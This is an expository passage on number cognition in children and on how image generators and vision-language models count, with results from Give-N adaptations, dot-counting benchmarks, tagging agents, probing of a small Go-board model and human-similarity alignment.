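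Psychologists attribute the estimates to an *approximate number system*, whose accuracy depends on the ratio between two quantities. Telling 8 dots from 16 is about as hard as telling 10 from 20, while telling 8 from 12 is harder, as Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*. The system improves with age. According to *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System*, six-month-olds can reliably distinguish quantities in a ratio of 1 to 2, nine-month-olds 2 to 3, and three-year-olds 3 to 4. Even at age three, the system is far too coarse to tell 12 from 13.

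Exact numbers beyond four therefore need a procedure. In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel described five principles that govern it:

- *One-to-one correspondence*: each item gets exactly one number word.
- *Stable order*: the number words always come in the same sequence.
- *Cardinality*: the last word used gives the number of items in the whole set.
- *Abstraction*: one can count anything, including a mixture of different things.
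- *Order irrelevance*: the total is the same whichever item one starts with.

A child can understand these principles and still lose her place in a row of twenty stickers. Researchers sometimes separate understanding from skill by asking children to judge somebody else's count. In *Quantitative Deficits of Preschool Children at Risk for Mathematical Learning Disability*, children watched a puppet count a row of red and black checkers, sometimes from right to left, and said whether the count was OK.

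### From "three" to every number

Reciting number words is much easier than knowing what they mean. American children can often recite to ten or higher before they know what "one" means. But *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* found that among the Tsimane', an indigenous Amazonian people, children who couldn't yet give two objects on request typically listed no more than three to five number words.

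The standard test of what a child understands about counting is *Give-N*. In the version *Early number word learning* describes, an experimenter puts a pile of plastic cars in front of the child and asks for one car for a puppet. If the child gives N cars correctly, the experimenter next asks for N + 1, and otherwise for N − 1. A "three-knower" gives three cars correctly at least two times out of three but fails at least two times out of three when asked for four. A child who can give five is classed as a "cardinal-principle knower", someone who understands what counting is for.

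A one-knower gives one object when asked for "one" and a handful when asked for any other number. The child takes months to learn "two", and more months to learn "three" and perhaps "four". After that, children no longer need several months for each new number. As *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* explains, they seem to realize that the counting routine they learned long before will produce sets of any size.

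*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines the psychologist Susan Carey's account of this step. The child has memorized a list of number words and matched the first few to sets that she can subitize. She then infers that if a word names sets of *n* things, the next word in the list names sets of *n* + 1. This rule gives a meaning to every number word she will ever learn, so it matters more than any particular number.

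Silver and colleagues review evidence that children partly understand the next number above their assigned level. In their own study, 143 children with an average age of 3.7 years saw two pictures and were asked to point to the one with, for example, four ducks. They did better when the ratio between the two sets was larger, which suggests they were estimating, and when the numbers were smaller, which suggests they were tracking individual objects. So the levels are probably a simplification, but nobody has found children who learn "nine" before "seven".

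### Give-N for an image generator

In *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, Rane, Ku and colleagues (2024) adapted Give-N for Parti, a Google model that draws pictures from written descriptions. They chose 40 foods and animals whose names children learn early and asked for each in every number from 1 to 15. A prompt might be "five lemons". Human raters counted the objects in the pictures. The researchers tested three sizes of the model, with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

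They also wrote a smaller set of prompts about apples, oranges, bananas, cats and dogs, each with a usual or an odd adjective. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the number requested and the number drawn.

| Prompt | 350M | 3B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjective ("five lemons") | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Usual adjective ("three fluffy dogs") | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Odd adjective ("three spiky dogs") | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

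The 20B model was fairly reliable only up to four, although its correlation of 0.68 might suggest that it could more or less count. It did better than the smaller models at five and six, but did poorly from seven onwards.

A hypothetical system shows how both can be true. It draws the right number of objects for requests from one to four and eight objects for every larger request. Over the numbers 1 to 15, its pictures correlate with the requests at 0.78, higher than for any Parti model on the plain prompts, even though it draws the same number of objects for "nine" and "fourteen". Another system that always drew one object too many would be wrong every time, but its correlation would be 1.0.

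A correlation only measures whether requests for more items go with pictures containing proportionally more items. A child who grabs a larger handful for "ten" than for "five" would score quite well, and so would almost any system that associates number words with rough amounts. But the concept of seven requires exactly seven, not six or eight. The two dot-counting systems showed the same gap between their distance tables and their choices. Here, though, the correlation is between a system's behaviour and the correct answer, so the gap should be easier to notice.

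Rane and colleagues conclude that the inductive step is missing at all three sizes. If a model had the rule that each number word means one more than the last, drawing seven objects should be only slightly harder than drawing six, because the extra object adds one more chance for error. They compare the models with children aged about 3 to 4.

The exception at "nine" supports this conclusion. All three models were more accurate at nine than at the neighbouring numbers, and the researchers noticed that the nine objects were often in a 3 × 3 grid. They suggest that the training data may contain many such grids with "nine" in the caption. If that's right, the models had learned "nine" as the name of a layout. Someone who understood the number could also draw nine scattered objects, and could draw eight by leaving one out.

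The results for odd adjectives are harder to interpret. The abstraction principle implies that spiky dogs are no harder to count than fluffy ones, but the correlations fell with odd adjectives at every model size (for the 20B model, the drop was statistically significant only with a rank correlation). Children are sensitive to context too. The researchers recall a two-year-old who gave one treat to each of his dogs but couldn't, or wouldn't, give one pea to each of his toy trains. A model that draws spiky dogs poorly may also produce images where raters can't tell where one dog ends. Binding errors like those of the vision-language models are another possible cause of the drop.

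Parti could draw recognizable objects, and it could lay out nine of them when they could go in a grid. Its trouble may still have been with drawing rather than number, as a person who can't draw may still know what five means. I think this objection shows only that the study can't tell which part of the model is at fault, since the behaviour is missing either way.

Other image generators of the time had similar limits. Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, tested seven, and the best, DALL·E 3, drew the right number in 45.2% of cases. Accuracy fell with each increase in the number requested, and it also fell sharply when a prompt asked for two kinds of object, even with no more than four of each. They also borrowed the broken fork from the research on children, with prompts such as one for two forks, one of them in two pieces. No model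 did clearly better than chance on the group of tasks that included those prompts. These results are for 2024 generators and don't show how well current ones perform.

### From 3 dots to 150

Vision-language models face the easier task of counting what is already in a picture. The studies of 2024 and 2025 found that they were accurate up to about four or five objects and then got worse. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 682 images. Of these, 302 showed synthetic dots or shapes, mostly black discs on white, and the rest were photographs of 2 to 10 or 8 to 80 objects. This is a workshop paper by independent researchers, and the whole study cost about $153, so the exact figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily.

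To summarize each model, they define a counting range called *R80*, which is the largest number of dots up to which the model gives the exact answer at least 80% of the time. Raw accuracy jumps around, so they first fit a curve that can only stay level or go down:

$$R_{80}=\max\{\,n : \hat a(n)\ge 0.8\,\}$$

Here $\hat a(n)$ is the fitted accuracy on pictures with $n$ dots. For example, if a model gets 70% right with six dots and 90% with seven, the fitted accuracy for both is the average, 80%.

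The table shows the results when the researchers asked for nothing but a number. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | R80 on dots | Right on photos of 2–10 objects | Right on photos of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 [3, 20] | 74% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 [6, 7] | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 [6, 15] | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 [6, 9] | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 [4, 9] | 71% | 23% |
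| GPT-5 mini | 7 [3, 12] | 67% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 [6, 50] | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 [50, 200] | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 [100, 200] | 89% | 52% |

The common claim that models lose count beyond a few items now holds for only some of them. Two of the nine models can give the exact number of dots even when there are so many that most people would want to keep a written tally.

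The intervals are very wide, though. Grok 4.20's range could be 3 or 20. The researchers showed it only four of the main dot pictures at each count they tried, so a single mistake takes it from 100% to 75%, below the line. There is better evidence that the top models have long ranges than there is for the exact length of those ranges. The data don't establish that the two Gemini models are equally good, or that 150 is the limit for either one.

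Photographs are much harder. The 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a subset of 100 photos, and it scored 48.5% on the full 200. Even the two best models were right about 20% of the time when a photo contained 61 to 80 objects. Real objects overlap and vary in size, so this drop reflects trouble both with counting and with deciding what counts as one object.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* found a similar decline for Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic shapes with patterned backgrounds. The model was right 87% of the time with up to 10 objects, 42% with 10 to 20, and 6% with 40 to 50. Those figures exclude one pattern because all the models counted the bubbles in its background as objects, though a person asked to count "the objects" might well count them too.

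### Watching a model count

Children who are learning to count point at things, so an observer can see them skip one or point at another twice, which a wrong total alone wouldn't show. Jia and colleagues gave the models a way to point. In their setup, CountAgent, a model specifies the coordinates of an object, and a program draws a numbered tag there and returns the picture. The model can look at the tags and add more before it answers. Other tools zoom in, grey out counted objects or add a grid. None of the tools recognizes anything, so the model has to find the objects itself.

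Tagging mostly failed to improve accuracy. It raised the scores of four of the nine models on photos of up to ten objects, and only one gain (Qwen3-VL-32B, from 66% to 79%) was clearly more than noise. On the dots, it lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 30 percentage points. But the researchers could also compare the tags with the true positions of the objects. They classified each tag as on target, a duplicate (on an object that already had a tag) or a phantom (on no object), and counted each untagged object as an omission.

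On one photograph of 25 apples, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped one apple, tagged each of the others once and answered 24. In dense scenes, models that could point accurately mostly made this kind of mistake. Like children, they skipped objects far more often than they counted them twice. Other models couldn't point well enough for their tags to be much use. GPT-5 mini missed 79 of every 100 objects, and Grok 4.5 placed about as many phantom tags as there were objects.

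A model can also follow one counting principle and break another. Qwen3-VL-8B was good at cardinality, since its answer matched its number of tags 95% of the time, but its one-to-one correspondence was very poor, since it missed 47 of every 100 objects. Grok 4.5's answer matched its number of tags only 37% of the time.

### Do the tags produce the answer?

A model might arrive at 24 first and then place 24 tags to match. To test for this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag after the model's first round of tagging, or added one to an object that had none. This intervention changes the model's external record, whereas those described earlier change its internal state.

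After a removal, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of cases, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's final answer matched the number of tags visible in the picture 84% of the time, and Flash-Lite's did so 87% of the time. The researchers conclude that "the trace is the computation" for models that can point.

That is too strong, because when a model restores a missing tag, the picture returns to what it would have shown anyway, and a model that already had the right number would also match the tags. The opposite change has the same weakness, since the extra tag goes on a real object. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which rarely repaired the tags but almost always answered with the number of visible tags, so it does seem to read its answer from them.

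However, the paper also reports that when the researchers allowed Gemini 3.7 Flash only one tag per turn, it stopped early and left 68% of the dots untagged, yet still gave the exact total 85% of the time. It can't have got those answers by counting tags. It had also scored 100% on the same pictures without any tags. The tags show something the model can do, but perhaps not how it normally gets its answer.

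### Counting backwards

If order doesn't matter, a model should get the same total whether it tags the dots from top left to bottom right or the other way round. The researchers tried both orders on 68 pictures. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, they also repeated each order to see how often the total changed even when the order stayed the same.

| Model | Same total when repeating one order | Same total in opposite orders |
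|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Going backwards may simply be awkward for models, as it is for people, so the researchers also turned pictures upside down. A model can then work in ordinary reading order and still go through the dots in the opposite sequence. The extra disagreement shrank from 22 percentage points to 10 for Flash-Lite and from 52 to 35 for Qwen3-VL-8B. For Gemini 3.7 Flash it was zero.

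The weaker models may still have the order-irrelevance principle despite this result. A person who miscounts a crowd in one direction may miscount it differently in the other, but if she understands the principle, she will know that at least one total is wrong. Children make that kind of judgement in the puppet test, but nobody asked the models to make it. The result does show that the models' totals depended on something that has no bearing on number, so at least some of their answers can't be reports of how many dots there were.

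### People fail at a glance too

People can't say exactly how many dots they saw in a brief flash either, once there are more than about four. *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System* recounts that even children who can count out ten objects don't answer "ten" when an experimenter briefly shows them ten items. These children understand what counting is for, but their estimates are still poor. So when a model answers immediately and gets fourteen dots wrong, it makes the same kind of mistake as a person with a good concept of fourteen would.

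I find this reply convincing but incomplete. The older tests, which marked a numerical answer right or wrong, often compared a model's quick estimate with a person's careful count. The important difference is in how accurately each can count when given time. A person given a minute to count fourteen dots will get the number right.

Some models improve when they can write out their reasoning before answering. Flash-Lite's R80 rose from 7 to 15, and to 20 with tags. But Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 mini have no dependable routine for using the extra time. Writing out the reasoning cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a common set of dot pictures from 52% to 22% and left GPT-5 mini's range unchanged.

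Many of the models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt asks only for a number, so their direct answers aren't all equivalent to a person's glance. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 tokens (pieces of text) of hidden reasoning per answer, and 3,146 when there were 150 dots. When the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 to 2 and Flash-Lite's from 7 to 4. They couldn't switch it off for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its range of 150 is closer to a person's slow count than to subitizing.

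### What a long exact range would prove

Being able to count high is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept of number. A stadium turnstile can count to 50,000 without a mistake, but it lacks the concept. It has no way to represent that the crowd stays the same size when people change seats, and it counts someone who leaves and comes back as two people. A four-year-old who loses track at twenty may well have the concept.

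Psychologists credit a child with the principle behind all numbers once she correctly hands over five toy cars in the Give-N task. Children who manage five usually manage six and seven as well, so five is good evidence that they have the rule. No such regularity holds for models, so the same score is not good evidence that a model has the rule. Parti's largest version improved at five and six but not beyond, and a VLM with an R80 of 7 would pass Give-N but fail at twelve.

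In the main set of pictures, all the discs are the same size, so number and area are again correlated. Some additional pictures have discs with a radius of 6 pixels instead of 14, and a system that relied on area would take 60 of these for about 11 of the larger ones. Others have mixed shapes and colours, red discs to count among blue ones, or discs that can touch. Gemini 3.7 Flash got all 56 additional pictures right. This rules out area as the basis for its counts and is much better evidence of a number concept than the figure of 150.

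The inferences remain untested. *Everything is Infinite* describes a way to distinguish a rule from a memorized list in children by asking for the next number in an unfamiliar counting system as well as in English. The text version would be too easy for a model, since it has been trained on a vast amount of arithmetic. A better test would connect the words to the picture. One could show Flash-Lite thirty scattered dots, tell it that there are thirty, and then show the same dots rearranged with one more in red. A system with the concept of number would say thirty-one without counting, although thirty is well beyond the range in which it can report quantities exactly. Parts of this competence may not need number words. Koopman, Arre and colleagues (2019), in *One-to-one correspondence without language*, found that baboons were better at choosing between two quantities of food when the experimenters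 laid out the food to show which items matched.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's written reasoning is another reason not to read too much into its range. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its R80 was 80 instead of 150. Jia and colleagues looked at the 30 replies to pictures with at least 80 dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row and got the exact total each time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. Eight of those totals were also exact, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model counted.

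## Where a vision-language model loses the count: the Go-board experiment

A model that answers "49" for a picture of 75 stones may have failed to tell the stones apart, to work out how many there were, or to turn the amount into the right number word. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, where they call them failures of visual individuation, magnitude awareness and symbolic mapping. They attribute the miscounting to symbolic mapping, the step from amount to word.

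### A model that never saw fifty stones

Outsiders can't control a commercial model's training data, so the researchers built a tiny VLM from scratch, with a two-layer image encoder and a two-layer text decoder. Its task was to count the black stones in pictures of 19-by-19 Go boards. Each board also had white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the model couldn't infer the count from how full the board was alone. Each stone exactly filled one of the 361 patches into which the encoder divides the picture.

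The decoder first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with answers up to 99. Then the whole model learned to count stones, but only up to 49, while it continued training on text with answers up to 99. With 8,192 examples for each number of stones, it trained on about 410,000 different boards. By the end of training, it had often given "75" as the answer for a string but had never been shown a board with 75 stones.

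A system that used one concept of number for both tasks should have been able to say that there were 75 stones, but this one couldn't. Its accuracy on boards was 100% up to 49 stones and fell to 0% at 50. On strings, its accuracy was 100% up to 99 and dropped sharply at 100.

Pang and colleagues treat the text result as proof that the model had the algorithm for counting, but they concede that the collapse at 100 shows it hadn't learned a general rule. That concession seems worth taking seriously, even though 100 is also the first three-digit answer. Children extend counting to new numbers after learning three or four of them. By that standard, the model lacked the concept in text as well as in pictures, so the experiment can't show what happens when a system that has the full concept of number in language is given new pictures.

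### The hidden number

To find out whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's activations) to output 1 for a patch with a black stone and 0 for any other patch. They used only boards with up to 49 stones. Adding up its verdicts over the whole board gives what they call the *hidden number*:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's representation of patch $i$ and $f$ is the probe. The *vision gap* is $|N_H-N_G|$, where $N_G$ is the true number of stones, and the *language gap* is $|N_H-N_P|$, where $N_P$ is the model's answer.

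On a board with 75 black stones, a perfect probe outputs 1 for 75 patches and 0 for the other 286, so the hidden number is 75 and the vision gap is 0. The language gap is 26 if the model answers "49" and 69 if it answers "6". In the experiment, the vision gap stayed at practically zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50 stones.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. On boards with up to 49 stones, they hid the patches of *k* black stones from the model's attention. If they hid three of 40 stones, for example, the model's answer should drop to 37. The answer dropped by the right amount nearly every time for *k* up to 4. For *k* = 5, it did so in 77.2% of cases according to the paper's text, and 73.25% according to a figure caption. The researchers suspect that hiding so many patches disturbs the model's attention more generally.

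This is good evidence that, within the trained range, each stone's patch adds one to the total. But the researchers didn't run this test on boards the model miscounts. Hiding 30 stones on a board of 75 and checking whether the model answers "45" would show whether the patches on crowded boards are still usable.

### The adding happened outside the network

The probe's 361 verdicts, one for each point on the board, show that the encoder's output records where the black stones are. The researchers get the hidden number by adding up those verdicts, so a hidden number of 75 isn't evidence that anything in the network represents 75.

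Even the plan is fairly easy to recover. Because each stone fills one patch, a short program that checked which patches of the original picture were black would also get a hidden number of 75, without a network. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier probing studies on similar grounds, noting that with simple synthetic images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. The probe's ability to handle 120 stones after training on 49 is not very impressive either, because it judges one patch at a time, and each patch is still black, white or empty.

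The boards also contain nothing like a broken fork or a dog behind a lamp post, so they hardly test what the model treats as one object. Since all the black stones are the same size, the total black area increases in proportion to their number, even with white stones on the board.

In principle, the network needs only one more step to get the total. Attention can average over patches, and the average of the probe's classifications on a board with 75 stones is 75/361, or 0.208. But the network would have to compute that average and distinguish it from the 0.205 of a board with 74 stones, when no board in training went above 0.136. It could fail at this step, before it has to name the number.

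An appendix to the paper leaves open whether the decoder ever counts the stones. Probes on every layer of the decoder scored 100% on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and Pang and colleagues conclude that the exact number is present right up to the last layer. However, they describe these probes as an extension of the single-patch probe, trained on boards with up to 49 stones. A classifier that sorted whole boards into the categories 0 to 49 would score 0% on the larger counts because it would have no category for them. So the probes almost certainly classified single patches again, and their scores show that information about where the stones are survives in the decoder.

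A more informative probe would test for the total where the model produces its answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) does this for counts of 1 to 9, training separate probes on the last text token to recover the true count and the count the model will give. It concludes that the true count is present but misaligned, which fits the claim that some models have the right total and misreport it, at least for small numbers.

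Che and colleagues went further and intervened on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. While the model processed the picture with three dots, they replaced some of its internal states with those from the picture with five and checked whether the answer became "five". In the first 14 or so layers, this worked when they replaced the states of the image patches. From layer 15 onwards, that effect dropped sharply, and replacing the state at the last position of the prompt worked instead, most often at layer 23. So this network does gather the count into one place by itself.

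They also plotted the model's internal states in two dimensions. Pictures with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, but this one suggests that the model represents larger totals less distinctly even before it names them. If so, symbolic mapping isn't the only source of error.

### Matching without naming

Pang and colleagues have better evidence of magnitude awareness from a task in which nobody adds anything up for the model. They trained it to judge whether a board and a string contained the same number of items, again with no more than 49 stones on a board. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, where it could name nothing, its accuracy was above 70%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy began to fall partway through that range and was down to chance from 100 to 120. (The paper's introduction gives the matching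 of 110 stones with 110 letters as an example of success, which its own results contradict.)

This shows that some information about amount reaches the decoder, though perhaps only rough information. A model that could judge 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would be right about 70% of the time. The score also depends on how far apart the two amounts in each unequal pair were, since a crude estimate is enough to tell 75 from 50. People make crude estimates too, and we wouldn't say that their link between number and word is broken.

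But the model's wrong answers clustered on 49, on small numbers such as 5 and 6, and on blanks. These don't look like estimates, since someone who glanced at 75 stones might say 70 or 80. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on memorized answers when it can't get from the amount to the word for it. That is plausible for 49, the highest answer it learned to give for a board.

The fives and sixes may have a more mundane cause. The model writes its answers digit by digit, and none of its training boards had 50 to 69 stones, so an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended there. On a board with 58 stones, it may write a correct 5 and then stop, which exact scoring would count as a complete failure. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check whether the fives come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones.

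### Fractured magnitude

The researchers explain the collapse with their *fractured magnitude hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, VLMs learn one system for amounts in pictures and a separate one for amounts in text, rather than one "universal number space". The two systems are connected only by the pairings that happened to occur in training, so a model can represent 75 stones and 75 letters without representing them as the same number. Pang and colleagues infer that more data won't be enough, and that designers need to build in some pressure towards a shared representation.

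The evidence for two systems comes from attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. The researchers removed heads one after another to find the smallest set that each task needed. In 73.58% of cases, the sets for counting stones and counting letters shared no heads.

One can't tell whether the 73.58% figure is evidence of anything without knowing how many heads each task needed. The decoder has only four heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task needed just one head, picked at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time, so 73.58% is about what chance would produce. If each needed two, random picks would be completely separate only 17% of the time, and 73.58% would be impressive.

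Separate components can also do the same job. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, including counting objects in a picture or in a written list. On average, only 18% of the components that mattered for the picture version also mattered for the text version. Yet when the researchers swapped the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the two versions, performance hardly changed. Swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced it substantially.

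Nikankin and colleagues also found that image representations come to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, too late to help much. Feeding these later representations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. In these models, the connection between the two seems to exist but form late, which is a milder problem than having no connection.

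One could test the hypothesis by training the small model on a few more boards, say with 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 stones, and then asking it about the numbers in between. If it could correctly name 73 stones, it already had a shared number space that lacked only a few connections. If it had to learn every number separately, its representation of number would indeed be fractured.

### The test on a large model

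Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy at counting stones dropped after five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy at counting letters stayed above 50%. The vision gap averaged less than 0.1, but the language gap grew quickly beyond four stones. Probe accuracy was 99.37% on the image encoder's output and over 99% on the first 40 layers of the decoder, then declined slightly in the last 20 or so. When the model miscounted letters, it was often off by exactly one, but its errors with stones varied widely.

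The pattern of gaps resembles the small model's, but the cause is almost certainly different. The small model failed on numbers that the researchers had withheld, whereas Qwen3-VL has surely seen many pictures of eight things with the number in the caption. Its instructions also said to write down the count for each row before giving a total. A row holds at most six stones, so a model that followed them would need only small numbers and some addition in text. If it still got 15 wrong, it probably miscounted the stones in at least one row, which a missing link between the amount 15 and the word "fifteen" wouldn't explain.

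The researchers infer that the problem comes from the architecture of VLMs. Two Gemini models count 150 dots exactly, which makes this harder to believe, although Google might have changed either the architecture or the training data to achieve that.

### Number in digits

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for a shared number space, using addition and subtraction problems instead of stones. They gave Gemma4-12B, a model that takes text and images, problems such as 17 + 35, either as text or as a picture of the written sum. For each format, they looked for a small set of directions that control the answer, using 22 directions in the model's 3,840-dimensional internal state. If the directions do control the answer, copying the values along them from a problem whose answer is 52 into a run on 17 + 14 should make the model answer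 "52". This worked 69% to 86% of the time with directions learned for the same format and operation.

Directions learned from text or pictures recovered only 53.2% of the effect when applied to the other format. They should have worked equally well on both if the two formats used the same directions. After a single rotation and a change of scale, they recovered 91.4%, on problems that hadn't been used to find the rotation. The numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both formats, like two maps of one town drawn at different scales and with north in different places. RSA would not have shown the difference, since rotating and rescaling the arrangement doesn't change the relative distances within it.

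This is evidence against the idea that VLMs keep all numerical information in pictures separate from that in text. However, Gemma4 was reading digits in these pictures and never had 52 things to count. Given both studies, the gap may be between number words and collections of things in a picture, and have less to do with vision and language as such.

Work on text alone suggests why that gap is hard to close. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used RSA to show that language models from different families represent numbers in similar ways. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this similarity and found that, in every model they studied, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The vectors for 17, 27 and 37, for example, have something in common. The same periods appear in a tally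 of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A model can have this pattern without being able to use it. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM had the stronger repeating pattern.

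They prove with a simple example that such a mismatch is possible. Suppose a model represents each number by one value, the sum of its tens and ones digits. Numbers ending in 7 then average exactly one more than numbers ending in 6, so the representation has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. But 37 and 46 both get the value 10, so no probe can tell which of them ends in 7.

Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common it was. The repeating patterns remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. A usable representation therefore depended on the context in which numbers appeared, including the surrounding words and other numbers. Two language models can agree closely on how numbers are used in text without either having learned anything about collections of things. A heap of 37 stones has no last digit, so a concept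 of number that covers both stones and words has to connect an amount with a base-ten name. Similarity between language models doesn't provide that connection.

### Number from putting and taking

Kondapaneni and Perona (2020), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, approached number from the side of things. They imagined a child playing with a bowl of small objects, who can put one in, take one out or shake the bowl. Their network got a picture from before the action and one from after it, and had to work out which action had taken place. The bowl never contained more than three objects, and the network got no numbers or number words. (Its first three layers came from a network already trained on photographs, so it didn't learn to see from play alone.)

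The network reduced each picture to a point. When the researchers gave it new pictures with up to 30 objects, the points lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. Pictures with up to about six objects formed separate clusters, one for each number, and beyond about eight the clusters merged. To estimate a number, the researchers measured a picture's distance from the empty bowl, using the distance between zero and one as the unit:

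$$\hat n=\frac{\text{distance from the empty bowl}}{\text{distance between zero and one}}$$

The estimates were within 10% to 15% of the true number. For larger amounts they were slightly too low, as people's estimates tend to be. In one version the objects varied in size and contrast, which made brightness a poor guide to their number. The researchers found no sign that the objects' total area or spread explained the results either.

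A single coordinate of the network's output already follows the amount, so nobody has to add up verdicts to get this total, as they do for the hidden number. The training task partly explains why the coordinate follows the amount. Shaking moves the objects without changing their number, so a network that has to recognize shaking must learn to ignore position. Putting and taking each change the number by one. These inferences are part of the concept of number, and a model doesn't have to learn them to count stones on a board.

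But the network learned something closer to the approximate number system than to counting. It made errors on fewer than 1% of the actions with up to three objects, and it got steadily worse with more. It could put seven and eight in the right order but could not reliably recognize that somebody had turned seven into eight by adding one object.

Kondapaneni's doctoral thesis, *Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance* (2025), presents such tasks as a way to train "human-aligned representations of number". The tasks might give a VLM an ordering of amounts that extends well beyond its training, which the board-counting experiment left in doubt. The VLM would still have to learn the number words separately. To test whether the bowl network could take the inductive step that Carey describes in children, researchers could teach it the words for its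 first few clusters and the order of the remaining words, then see what it called a bowl with eight objects.

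## Teaching a vision model to judge similarity as people do

The bowl network learned to order amounts because its task required it. Training a model on people's own judgements is a more direct way to make its representations human-like, and researchers have collected millions of similarity judgements. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The person doesn't need a rating scale, and the two remaining pictures are the pair they find most alike.

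THINGS, a public database of object pictures, includes 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people. The choices cover 1,854 objects, each shown in one picture. Those objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

### One triplet, step by step

In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they focus more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

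Many vision models only turn pictures into vectors, so researchers have to infer the model's odd-one-out choice from the vectors. They measure how similar two pictures are by the dot product of their vectors. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most alike, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model represents each picture by two values, one for how mammal-like the object is and one for how sandy the background looks. The fox is (1, 2), the starfish (0, 1) and the cat (1, 0). The similarity of fox and starfish is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, while that of fox and cat is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The model therefore picks the cat. Researchers can also turn the similarities $S$ into probabilities, which show how close the decision was:

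$$P(\text{fox and cat most alike})=\frac{e^{S_{\text{fox,cat}}}}{e^{S_{\text{fox,cat}}}+e^{S_{\text{fox,starfish}}}+e^{S_{\text{starfish,cat}}}}$$

Now double every picture's mammal value and halve its background value.

| Most similar pair | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after reweighting | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 2 | 67% | 0.5 | 3% |
| Fox and cat | 1 | 24% | 4 | 95% |
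| Starfish and cat | 0 | 9% | 0 | 2% |

The model now picks the starfish, as people do. It already encoded that the fox and the cat are both mammals, and a linear probe could have read this, but the information had too little weight in the comparison.

Guessing matches a person's answer a third of the time. No system can reach 100%, because people disagree. For example, there is no obvious answer for a set of lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. The best achievable score on THINGS is about 66.7%, so a model that scores 50% is halfway between guessing and the best achievable score.

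### A teacher and its students

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues), published in *Nature* in November 2025, presents a method for training vision models on these judgements. The team was mostly at Google DeepMind, and Muttenthaler also worked on the survey of representational alignment. Before this training, a standard image classifier called ViT-B agreed with people on 34.9% of THINGS triplets, barely better than guessing. DINOv2, which had done best on the geometry puzzles, agreed with them on 51.2%.

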